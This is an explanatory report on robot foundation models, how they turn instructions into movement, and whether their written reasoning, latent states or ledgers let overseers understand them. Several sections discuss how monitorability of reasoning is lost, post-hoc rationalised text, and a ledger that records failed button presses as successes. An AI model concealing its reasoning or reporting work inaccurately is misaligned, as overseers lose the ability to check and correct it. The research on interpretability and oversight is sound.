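# Understanding and controlling robots that do not reason in words

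## How a robot foundation model turns an instruction into movement

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on recordings of many tasks, and often of many robot bodies. It takes an instruction in ordinary words and camera images of the scene, and outputs numbers that drive the motors. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which developers make by further training an existing model of images and text to output actions.

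Many of these models produce no readable text before the arm moves. An engineer who wants to know why the arm went left has a few hundred output numbers to examine, along with millions of unlabeled intermediate numbers that the model computed to produce them. What the engineer can learn from these numbers about the robot's goal, reasons and next action depends on how the model produces them.

The example used throughout is a robot arm at a table with a black bowl, a plate and some other objects. Its instruction is "put the black bowl on the plate".

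### From separate modules to one network

An older robot would handle the bowl with a chain of programs. A perception module finds the objects and records their positions. A planner uses those positions and a goal condition (bowl on plate) to work out a sequence of reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. A controller then drives the joints along the planned path, correcting the motors whenever the measured position drifts from the intended one. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) calls this a modular decision–planning–control pipeline. An engineer can read the goal as an explicit condition in the program and inspect what each module passes to the next. If the gripper closes on air, the engineer can check the log to see whether perception misplaced the bowl or the planner chose a bad path.

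Robots with analytical controllers mostly repeat narrow routines, because engineers have to anticipate the objects and situations the robots will meet. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the state of the art has moved from these controllers to networks that use examples to learn the whole mapping from instruction to movement.

In robotics, a "policy" is any function that maps a robot's observations and instruction to an action. The old pipeline and the new network are both policies, but they differ in what happens between input and output.

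A VLA usually gets its policy by imitation. People steer a robot by remote control through a task, many times over, while software records the pictures, the joint positions and the movements. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. In the notation of Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, it maximises the average of

log π(a | o, ℓ)

where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction, a the demonstrated action or sequence of actions, and π the probability that the policy assigns to it. Neither a goal nor a reason appears in this formula. The score rises when the output matches what the demonstrator did. If the bowl stood in the same spot in every recording, a policy that ignored the bowl and always reached for that spot could score just as well as one that looked for it.

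### One call, step by step

For example, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, first converts its inputs into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Software cuts each camera image into small square patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction become lists of numbers in the same format, so the network can relate the word "bowl" to the patch that shows the bowl's rim.

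These tokens enter the backbone, the large part of the model that processes images and text. In π0.5 this is PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The backbone is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every token. These lists are called activations, and researchers who study what a robot "knows" mostly try to read or change them.

Before it moves, π0.5 does write something: a short subtask, for instance "pick up the black bowl". Black and colleagues split the model's job into two factors:

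π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The model uses the second factor to choose the subtask ℓ̂ from the scene and the full instruction. It uses the first to choose the movement from the scene and the subtask alone, so the original instruction affects the movement only through that written phrase. The phrase names the next step but does not specify where on the rim to grip or from which side to approach, and the model rewrites it less often than it computes new movements.

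The action expert, a separate and much smaller set of weights that takes in the backbone's internal state, generates the movement. In the predecessor model, *π0* (2024), it has 300 million parameters and the backbone has 3 billion. The action expert uses flow matching, a form of denoising, which means it starts from random numbers and corrects them bit by bit until they form a plausible movement. Many image generators produce pictures the same way.

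In training, the software takes a recorded movement A, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture and is trained to output the direction from the noise to the recording, A − ε. For example, if one of the demonstrator's values was 0.2 and the noise was −0.8, the halfway mixture is −0.3 and the correct output is +1.0. In use there is no recording, so the action expert starts with pure noise, computes a direction, shifts the numbers a small step that way, and repeats. With steps of 0.1, it would need ten rounds to reach a finished movement.

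According to Hou and colleagues, the usual motive for starting from noise is that human demonstrators solve the same task in different ways. If half of them pass a mug on the left and half on the right, a network that has to give one fixed answer tends towards the average, which goes through the mug. A network that starts from noise can settle on one side or the other. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Pan and colleagues that the advantage instead comes from the injected noise and the step-by-step computation, which keep the output close to the kinds of movement seen in training. Under either explanation, the same picture and instruction can lead to different movements on different draws of noise, so chance may be part of the reason a robot went left.

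The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements produced in one call. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of what happens inside six robot models, gives the dimensions for π0.5. A chunk holds 350 numbers, seven for each of 50 actions: three for the gripper's change in position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The action expert that produces them has 18 layers and a width of 1,024. Counting 1,024 activations per layer for each action gives about 920,000 activations in every round of denoising.

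The arm then carries out the chunk, the cameras take new pictures, and the next call begins. Hou and colleagues explain that chunks keep the motion smooth and limit the build-up of small errors. However, the policy gets no new pictures during a chunk, so if somebody nudges the bowl halfway through, it can react only at the next call. A rollout is a complete attempt at the task, made up of many such calls.

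Attention updates one token's list of numbers with information from other tokens' lists, and the designers decide which tokens may draw on which. In π0.5, the image and instruction tokens draw on one another. The action tokens draw on one another and on the backbone, but the backbone receives nothing from the action expert. The backbone's activations can therefore reflect the scene, the instruction and perhaps the kind of movement that suits them, but they cannot reflect which movement the noise led to in that call. A researcher who examines only the backbone may find the bowl and the plate represented there but miss what determined the arm's path.

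### Where text appears in the main designs

Not every robot model follows this plan, and the designs differ in how much readable text they leave behind.

The first VLA, RT-2, produced its actions as text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Google had earlier paired a large model in the cloud, PaLM-E, with a small one on the robot. PaLM-E wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and the small model translated them into motion. For RT-2, announced in July 2023, the team removed the small model and trained the large one to control the robot itself. For each camera image, RT-2 produced a string such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", which set the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, and the process repeated with a new image. RT-2 generalized better than the earlier system. When told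 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot grabbed the can and moved it toward her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. But the system no longer wrote an English command for each movement, and a person could learn from RT-2's text tokens only where the gripper would go next.

Models with a backbone and an action expert, such as the π0 family and Nvidia's GR00T models, don't even write actions as strings of numbers when they control the robot. (π0.5 still uses action tokens in the first phase of its training because they make training simpler.) These models take the instruction as text and may write out a subtask, or a longer description of the scene and plan, which researchers call an embodied chain of thought. All intermediate computation between the last written word and the motor commands stays in activations, which is called latent reasoning.

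Another design runs a slow network and a fast one together, as Google DeepMind's current robots do. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the slow one, a reasoning model named Gemini Robotics ER 2, which observes the room, works out the steps of a task, passes them to a VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. Its only output is text, according to its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026). With the bowl, it might write out two steps and check after the first whether the gripper holds anything. The VLA, which is the fast network, may output no text. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card of a VLA small enough to run on the robot, lists numerical actions as the sole output. The card describes this as a safety advantage, since a model that emits no text cannot emit harmful text, but the restriction also leaves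 an overseer without a written record of how the VLA carried out the steps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page lists both text and action as outputs for that earlier VLA, so leaving out text is a design choice.

World-action models, or WAMs, partly replace words with pictures. A WAM learns to predict future video as well as actions, and its developers usually start from a video generator. For the bowl, it might generate frames of the gripper closing on the rim and the bowl arriving on the plate. Zhang and colleagues distinguish four ways of connecting the prediction to the movement, only some of which produce video a person can watch.

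| Type of WAM | How the movement comes about | What a person can view |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine-then-execute | A video model generates future frames, and a separate network works out actions that lead to them | The predicted future, before the arm moves |
| Video features | The action network uses internal features of a video model that never finishes its video | Nothing directly, since the features are numbers |
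| Joint generation | One model generates frames and actions together | The predicted future, alongside the actions |
| Auxiliary prediction | The policy practises video prediction in training, and developers can remove that part before use | Nothing |

Zhang and colleagues define a WAM by a link between prediction and action while the robot is running. This fits the last row badly, because the model may no longer be making predictions at that stage. The broader definition, based on training, covers all four rows. Developers are under pressure to choose designs from the rows with nothing to view, since generating full video takes time that a moving robot may not have. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, with features alone, it is hard to tell whether the policy uses real information about the future or relies on details that happen to go with the task.

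Even a viewable prediction has limits as an explanation, because in the imagine-then-execute design a second network must turn the predicted frames into motion, and it can fail to reproduce them.

### What the robots can do in late 2026

Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, controls whole humanoids, including legs and five-fingered hands, but its success rate varies widely between tasks. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects Google DeepMind's figures for Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. The robot picked things up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and screwed in a bulb 36% of the time. A two-armed robot with simple grippers, which is closer to the arm in the bowl example, succeeded in 74.2% of attempts at general pick-and-place tasks.

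Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the team evaluated it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids, and that its success rate on some was up to 100% higher than that of earlier models. In Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, with 96% success. *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the same slow-and-fast arrangement there, with the reasoning model tracking the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands.

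A 96% success rate means about one failure in 25 operations. The number of failures per shift is unknown because the company has not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. It describes the project as a proof of concept. Still, robots of this kind have reached real production lines, and the part of the system that moves their hands is the hardest to interpret.

### Three separate questions about one movement

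Suppose the arm swings to the left and lowers an open gripper over the black bowl.

The robot's current actions are the easiest thing to establish. The chunk lists the coming movements before the motors run, and sensors in the joints confirm them afterwards. An observer can learn from this what the robot will do in the next moment, but little about what it will do after that.

The robot's goal is harder to determine, because the same movement fits several goals. The policy may be reaching for the black bowl, reaching for whatever is at that spot, or replaying the path that most demonstrations took. These look the same in the familiar scene, but we can tell them apart by moving the bowl a hand's breadth to the right and running the policy again.

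Explaining why the robot moves as it does means identifying which of the network's inputs and activations caused the movement, so that changing their values would have changed the movement. An observer can know the robot's goal without knowing these causes. For example, an arm that follows the bowl wherever it goes may be finding it by its colour, by its shape, or by its position as the object nearest the plate. Which cue the arm uses determines what it does when someone puts a second bowl on the table.

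## What replaces written reasoning in robots

Current language models write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer a hard question. A person or a second model can check this text for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that it gives overseers a valuable but fragile way to catch bad intentions early. An engineer working with a robot arm usually has no such text to check.

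The argument starts from how these networks compute. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, information moves only upwards from layer to layer. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model outputs it as a token and then processes that token as input. The model must therefore use its text as working memory when a problem needs more consecutive steps than its layers can fit. Models also tend to write out reasoning they could have done without text.

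Korbak and colleagues described several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning. If developers reward only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable language. If they train the reasoning to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. A model designed to pass intermediate results along as numbers doesn't need to put them into words, and a model can carry out a harmful act that takes little reasoning without writing any of it down.

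Developers have little reason to keep written reasoning in a robot arm. Reaching for a black bowl doesn't require a long chain of reasoning, so a network with a few dozen layers may manage it in one pass. The arm also needs new movements several times a second, and each word the network writes delays the next movement.

### Four arrangements

Developers who advertise *latent reasoning* usually mean that the model computes extra internal states before the action, in place of reasoning text. The table uses the term in this sense, although every robot model reasons latently in the looser sense that some of its computation never becomes text. In the table, c is the context (pictures, instruction and any stored history), r is reasoning text, z is a set of internal states and a is the action chunk.

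| Arrangement | What the model learns | What it does on the robot | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the action | To write r from c, and to act from c and r | Writes r, then computes a | The text that went into the action |
| Text in training only | To write or match r, but to act from c alone | Computes a | Nothing, or text that the action did not use |
| Latent reasoning | To compute z, often with text as a starting point, and to act from c and z | Computes z, then a | Nothing directly, since z consists of numbers |
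| No intermediate reasoning | To act from c | Computes a | Nothing |

A robot that was trained to write out its reasoning but no longer does so can look exactly like one trained without any written reasoning. The two have the same inputs, outputs and delay, and differ only in their weights.

### Text before every action

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the embodied chain of thought. They trained OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before each movement. The text restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and names a direction to move, then gives the gripper's position in the image and the name and outline of each object. When one of their models was told to put a black bowl in a blue sink, it wrote a plan to move to the bowl, pick it up, move to the sink and drop it.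 It also wrote that the bowl was to the robot's right and chose "move right".

The team used other AI models to generate these reasons after people had steered the robots. A script turned the next four recorded time steps into one of 729 stock phrases, such as "move left", and Google's Gemini wrote a plan and short explanations to fit. The robot model therefore learned to write plausible explanations for movements people had already chosen, and these explanations may not match the people's own reasons.

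The text still raised success by 28 percentage points compared with OpenVLA trained on the same robot data without text, over 314 real-world trials per policy. Text about subtasks alone, with no positions or outlines, raised it by about 11 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the model locate things.

The text also helped people diagnose and correct the robot. When one arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its text showed that the model had labelled the hammer as the screwdriver. On the hardest tasks, where the robot succeeded 32% of the time, operators could interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT worked the remark into the robot's reasoning, and success rose by 48 percentage points. Zawalski and colleagues found that text and movement often agreed, but warned that the model could still write one plan and carry out another.

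Writing out this reasoning takes time. OpenVLA outputs 7 tokens per movement, and the version with reasoning outputs 350. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 0.3 to 0.5 calls a second for embodied chain of thought, against 3 to 4 for the same architecture on the same chip without it. At 0.4 calls a second, the arm waits two and a half seconds for each decision, long enough for someone to move the bowl. Zawalski and colleagues kept the written plan fixed for five steps at a time, but this increased speed by only 24%.

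### TacitVLA: learning to write without writing

In October 2026 Lu and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, tested whether a robot needs its text when it acts or only needs to have learned to write it. They trained three policies with the same basic design as π0.5, a backbone and an action expert:

- *Explicit Reasoning* writes its text, and the action expert draws on that text.
- *TacitVLA* learns to write the same text, but the action expert has no access to it.
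- *No Reasoning* never trains on reasoning text.

Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA share their training data, prompts, optimiser and loss function, which is

L = L_flow(a) + λ L_text(r, ã)

L_flow measures the error in denoising the movement. L_text measures the error in predicting the next token of the reasoning r and of ã. ã is a tokenised copy of the movement that speeds up training. The weight λ sets how much L_text counts.

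Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA differ only in one cell of the attention mask, the grid that sets which tokens (rows) may draw on which others (columns). That cell lets action tokens draw on reasoning tokens in Explicit Reasoning but not in TacitVLA. The gap between No Reasoning and TacitVLA therefore measures how learning to write reasoning affects the backbone. Any further gap between TacitVLA and Explicit Reasoning measures what access to the finished text adds.

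Lu and colleagues ran the comparison on four benchmarks, three with simulated robot arms and one with simulated driving. The results are success rates in percent, except for driving, which uses the benchmark's own score.

| Benchmark | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Delay per call, Explicit / TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, counting tasks | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 220 / 127 ms |
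| RMBench, four memory tasks | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 236–294 / 169–171 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered scenes | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 495 / 147 ms |
| PhysicalAI-AV, driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 269 / 127 ms |

TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning on all four, with up to 3.4 times less delay. Lu and colleagues explain that the reasoning text comes from context the action expert already has, so access to the text "adds computation, not information". A single reach apparently needs little extra computation.

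TacitVLA generates no text on LIBERO or in driving. During training, the driving model learned from written reasoning, such as a sentence about looking for a gap on the left because of a slow SUV ahead. It drives about as well as the version that writes out its reasoning, but an overseer never sees written reasons for what it does. The developers could have the model write the text while the car is already moving, as Lu and colleagues suggest for interpretability, but that text would not affect the action it described.

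LIBERO-Plus changes scenes in seven ways, and the policies' ranking varied among them. Under shifted camera views, Explicit Reasoning succeeded in 51.5% of cases, TacitVLA in 42.2% and No Reasoning in 41.0%, so access to the text seems to have helped. With sensor noise, TacitVLA succeeded in 60.0% and Explicit Reasoning in 51.1%, slightly below No Reasoning. The reported spread comes from repeated evaluations, not from retraining the policies, so chance differences in training could account for gaps like these. The results support the claim that text is unnecessary on average more strongly than the claim that it is unnecessary in every situation.

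### Where a written list survives

The largest gain over No Reasoning, 17.1 points on RMBench, comes almost entirely from one of the four tasks, in which the robot has to press buttons a set number of times. On that task, No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, Explicit Reasoning in 73.3% and TacitVLA in 74.3%. On the other three tasks, all the policies scored within a point of one another.

A camera image shows whether the black bowl is on the plate, but not how many times the robot has already pressed a button. The robot would have the same problem if it were told to lift the bowl and put it back three times, because the table looks the same after each round.

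On such memory tasks, both reasoning policies keep a ledger, a written list of the subtasks so far. Each call adds an entry, and later calls take the whole ledger as input. The No Reasoning policy has no ledger, so the 17.1 points reflect the combined effect of the ledger and the reasoning training. The ledger supplies information that the current picture lacks, which is broadly consistent with Korbak and colleagues' argument.

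TacitVLA avoids the delay by computing the movement first and writing the entry while the arm is moving. Its delay per call is

T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

where T_action is the time to compute the movement, T_reason the time to write the entry and T_exec the time the arm takes to carry out the chunk. On the counting tasks, writing takes 93 milliseconds and the movement 800, so the second term is zero.

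An overseer can read a ledger, but it records attempts, so a failed grasp leaves the same entry as a successful one. In the button task, the final ledger was correct in 99.7% of episodes, although the robot failed about a quarter of the time. In every TacitVLA failure, the ledger matched the instructed count but the number of physical presses did not, so anyone who checked only the ledger would have concluded that the robot had succeeded.

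### Training text that the robot could never write

Unlike TacitVLA, the policy in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cannot produce its text on request. The team had Gemini write a short physical explanation for each phase of a movement (approach, grip, rotate, withdraw) and converted the explanations into lists of numbers. During training, they used a small extra network to move the policy's internal representation of each action closer to the numbers for its phase, then discarded that network.

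On a task of picking up and adjusting a bottle, this policy succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts, against 79 for a policy trained on the same human demonstrations without explanations. A policy trained to predict the explanations as text succeeded 74 times, and one given them as input succeeded 71 times. The five-success gap between text prediction and training without explanations is well within chance, so it is weak evidence against TacitVLA. The 11-point gain is more credible, and the method also scored higher on two tasks that its explanations had not covered. The explanations shaped the policy's weights during training, but the finished robot has no component that can write explanations.

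### Reasoning in continuous states

Other developers keep a separate reasoning step but carry it out in numbers. LaRA-VLA, which Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Latent Reasoning VLA*, gets there in three stages of training:

1. The model learns to write an embodied chain of thought with subtasks, movements and the position of the target object. It also learns to predict the image encoder's numbers for the next camera picture, and to output actions as tokens.
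2. The trainers gradually mask out the words and put learned lists of numbers in their place, until no words remain. The penalty for wrong text falls to zero along the way.
3. An action expert learns to generate movement from these internal states.

By the end of the second stage, the states are trained only to reduce errors in predicting the next picture and the action, so nothing penalises a state for losing the meaning of the words it replaced. Bai and colleagues found that states with different roles form separate clusters when plotted. This is evidence that the states are organised, but an overseer could learn from the clusters only what kind of thing a state represents, not its content on a given occasion.

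Bai and colleagues compared five versions of their method on SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies trained on real robot data, to see which ingredient mattered. The success rate was 55.2% without reasoning, 58.3% with written text, 64.6% with latent states in place of text, 63.5% with latent predictions of the next picture, and 68.8% with both kinds of latent state (the full method). The benchmark has only 96 attempts, so the gains over no reasoning amount to three more successes for written text and 13 more for the full method. The full method's gain is probably real, but the ranking of the versions in between is uncertain.

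LaRA-VLA takes 135 milliseconds per call, compared with 4,434 for the original embodied chain-of-thought model. It is faster partly because it drops the written reasoning and partly because it is smaller, with 4 billion parameters to the older model's 7 billion.

Bai and colleagues believe chains of thought help because they give a computation structure, and the words are incidental. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, go further and argue that words are poorly suited to the job. A phrase such as "pick up the bowl" stays the same over many action chunks and gives little guidance on the movement needed now. Their model computes a set of internal vectors instead, and during training they check that a slowly updated copy of the model can predict the right action from the same vectors. Copies of a robot model can therefore share the reasoning with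 each other, but not with a person.

In *Think Less, Act Early*, Lei and Shan (2026) train latent states with rewards for completing the task and say explicitly that these states need no interpretable structure. For an overseer, this is close to the conditions Korbak and colleagues warned about, because rewards for outcomes shape reasoning that was never in words.

### Text that still guides the arm

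Despite the trend away from text, some models still write before they act. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues keep this text but train the model only on the parts that help predict the movement. Manipulation success was 28% higher than for models that write about everything. The filtering also halved the length of the text in one simulated test. It tended to keep short statements of the subtask, the direction of movement and the gripper's position, and to drop the sentences that justified them.

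*ARC*, a training recipe from an anonymous paper under review, supports written reasoning more strongly. The team labelled about 75,000 existing robot demonstrations with written traces that cover the current state, the reason for acting, a possible consequence, the intended effect, the next action, what to avoid and whether the task is complete. They then trained existing policies to act on these traces. While the robot runs, a separate vision-language model rewrites the trace from camera images, about once a second in one example. The policy keeps controlling the robot between updates, using the latest trace.

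π0.5's success rate on real robots rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a world-action model, went from 11% to 61% on a simulated benchmark of tasks that require reasoning. The gains on ordinary simulated tasks were smaller, at 17.3 points for π0.5 and 12 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy.

These figures are hard to square with TacitVLA, in which access to the text made no difference on average. Several differences between the experiments could account for it:

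- *Who writes the text.* TacitVLA's backbone writes from information that the action expert already has. In ARC another model writes the trace, and it may recognise objects or draw conclusions that the policy cannot.
- *Whether training forces the policy to use the text.* For π0.5, ARC includes deliberately contradictory traces and an extra loss that makes the policy sensitive to the difference. Explicit Reasoning had no such pressure, and its action expert may have learned to ignore much of the text.
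- *How hard the tasks are to understand.* ARC's gains are largest where the robot must work out what to do. On the unaltered LIBERO tasks, all three of Lu and colleagues' policies succeeded about 98% of the time, which left nothing for reasoning to improve.
- *What the baseline is.* ARC's headline figures compare a policy that has trained on traces and uses them with one that has done neither. Some of the gain may come from training alone, as it did in TacitVLA.

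The source of the text looks like the most important of these, given TacitVLA's own results. Text made a large difference in the button task, where it held a count that could not be read from the picture, and almost none where it restated the picture. A direct test would be to train ARC's policy on the same traces but mask them from the action expert. If success stayed near 90% on the real robots, the benefit would come from training on the traces. If success collapsed, the robot would depend on what the other model had written, which an overseer should prefer.

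### Language models at the controls

General language models have begun to control robots directly. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, specifies the exact positions a gripper should move to. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions to a specialised robot model. Astra can pause for seconds to think about its next movement, which is too slow for many tasks.

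Language models have quickly become better at controlling robots. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts. In a simulated test by Artificial Analysis, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models practised each of ten tasks five times, then were tested in new scenes with different rooms and lighting. They kept only the notes and code they had written, so people can read everything they carried over from practice.

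Specialised robot policies are no longer clearly ahead of language models. In October, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported that four leading language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of them, Paimon, at general manipulation such as opening doors and pouring. By late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second in its index of robot policies.

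Written memory helps these models too. In the RoboColiseum tests, a language model put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier steps, but in only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement.

Researchers disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replied that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. Playground's own projection supports the point about speed. If the recent pace holds, the best system could complete 90% of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark by late 2027, but would still need minutes for each.

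A language model that controls a robot may also direct a second network that does not reason in words. In tests before GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues make the commands between the two models more precise in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*. Their upper model reasons in words and can command the vision-language-action model (VLA) below it to move left, grasp at a certain point in the image or follow a path of such points. When the VLA reached for the wrong object after the command "move to toothbrush", the upper model detected the mistake and pointed to the toothbrush instead.

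### Which robots the problem concerns

Some robots therefore still reason in words. The argument for monitoring language models applies equally to a robot that a language model drives directly, with pauses to think. ARC and the system by Chen and colleagues also produce text that influences the robot's movement.

The problem affects robots that must react within a fraction of a second using a network small enough to carry. It also affects the fast lower layer of robots that plan in words. These systems include vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained without reasoning text, those that dropped it after training, and those that replaced it with internal states. Memory tasks are a partial exception because the ledger stays readable.

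A layered robot can put part of a task into words and leave the rest unwritten. With the black bowl, for example, the upper model might write that the bowl is still on the table and tell the VLA to grasp it at a certain point on the rim. An overseer can check that sentence against the camera picture. But a network that may produce no text controls how hard the fingers close and whether the arm swings past a glass on its way.

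## Whether a robot's written reasoning explains its actions

Some robot models still write out reasoning before they move. A model told to put the black bowl on the plate may write "the bowl is on the left, move left" and then move the arm left. The sentence may have caused the movement, or the network may have computed the movement from the camera image and written a sentence that happens to fit. Someone watching only the text and the arm would see the same thing in both cases.

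Much of the evidence comes from driving, where the action is a path for the car over the next few seconds. Several research groups have experimented on Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models, which write a short reason and then output a path, because Nvidia has published their weights.

### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a robot's reasoning text. The text is functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy selects its action.

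Written reasoning can improve a robot's performance without accurately describing how the robot chooses its actions. For example, learning to write reasoning improved TacitVLA's performance, even though its action expert had no access to the text. Extra tokens may also let a network do more computation, regardless of their content.

Text can also be faithful and still make the robot perform worse. Suppose the policy mistakes the plate for the bowl, writes "the bowl is on the right", and reaches right because of that sentence. The robot fails, but an engineer can learn why from the text.

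### Overwriting a step of the text

The driving model that Foutter and colleagues trained writes three steps before it outputs a path a from its camera images o. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a manoeuvre (z₂), and picks a speed decision and a steering decision from a fixed list (z₃). In a faithful policy, each step would depend only on the step before it:

o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

To test this, a researcher overwrites one step and lets the model continue from there. The policy is faithful if, for every step k and every replacement z′_k,

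p(a | do(z_k = z′_k), o, z_<k) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

The "do" means the researcher sets step k by hand instead of letting the model write it. The steps before it are z_<k, and the last step is z_K, which is z₃ here. E averages over the later steps the model might write after reading the replacement. In words, the path must follow from the replacement text, and the camera images and earlier text must not influence it in any other way.

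In Foutter and colleagues' example, the model has written "lane keeping" as its steering decision, and a researcher overwrites this with "turn right". No later steps remain, so the right-hand side of the equation is p(a | "turn right"), which requires the car to turn right. If the car keeps to its lane, information from the images has affected its path without passing through the text. With the robot arm, the researcher would overwrite "move left" with "move right" while the bowl stays on the left, and the arm would have to move right and miss the bowl.

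A working robot could not satisfy the formula literally, because the right-hand side contains no camera images. The words "turn right" would have to determine the whole path, including how to avoid the kerb. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Experiments on existing models use a looser version. The model still receives the images, and the researcher changes the words and checks whether the movement changes in the direction they imply.

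### Why agreement between text and action is not enough

Foutter and colleagues consider the overwriting test impractical as a training target, so they train for consistency instead. A judge can assess consistency from what the model wrote and did, without changing anything. For an earlier stage u and a later stage v, R(u, v) is 1 if v fits u and 0 if it does not. The whole output counts as consistent only if every checked pair fits:

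F = R(u₁, v₁) × R(u₂, v₂) × …

A faithful policy provably scores F = 1, provided the judge makes no mistakes. The policy produces each stage from the previous one alone, so neighbouring stages fit together. Information can pass between more distant stages only through the stages in between, so those pairs fit together too. Each pair therefore scores 1, and F, the product of these scores, is also 1.

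The proof assumes that the model moves sensibly from one stage to the next. A policy that turned left whenever it wrote "turn right" would satisfy the causal formula, because its text alone would control the path, but it would fail the consistency check. To explain the action, the text therefore has to control it through the meaning of its words.

A match between a robot's text and its movement does not prove that the text caused the movement. A policy might locate the bowl on the left and pass this result along two routes, one that writes "move left" and one that drives the arm. The text and movement would match every time because they have a common cause, but if a researcher overwrote the text with "move right", the arm would still go left. Foutter and colleagues call such text a post-hoc rationalisation.

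*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving model named ORION with two Alpamayo models in a simulator. ORION's text and speed agreed most often, in 74% to 100% of cases depending on the situation. The researchers then took text ORion had produced while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. ORION shortened its planned path in 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The text's meaning did not cause this effect, since shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect (81% and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the average reduction, to 0.85 metres.

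Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text and speed agreed in only 13% of cases at medium distance from a car blocking its lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute mismatches like this to timing, because the model's car slows early and the text still says to brake when it is barely moving. But the model passed the overwriting test. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened its planned path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. With an invented car in its text, it drove 20 metres less than usual over six seconds. As a control, the team replaced each model's text with an identical copy, and the predicted paths did not change.

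The simulator's images differ from the real footage in Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on its text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

When written reasoning controls a car, errors in the text can cause driving errors. When the team inserted text describing a clear road, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped when it wrote its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Even within one model, the text's influence depends on how strongly the image contradicts it.

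### What replacing the text does to a robot arm

DeepThinkVLA is a model with 2.9 billion parameters that controls a simulated arm. It writes a paragraph before each chunk of ten actions. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, partly to make the actions depend on the text.

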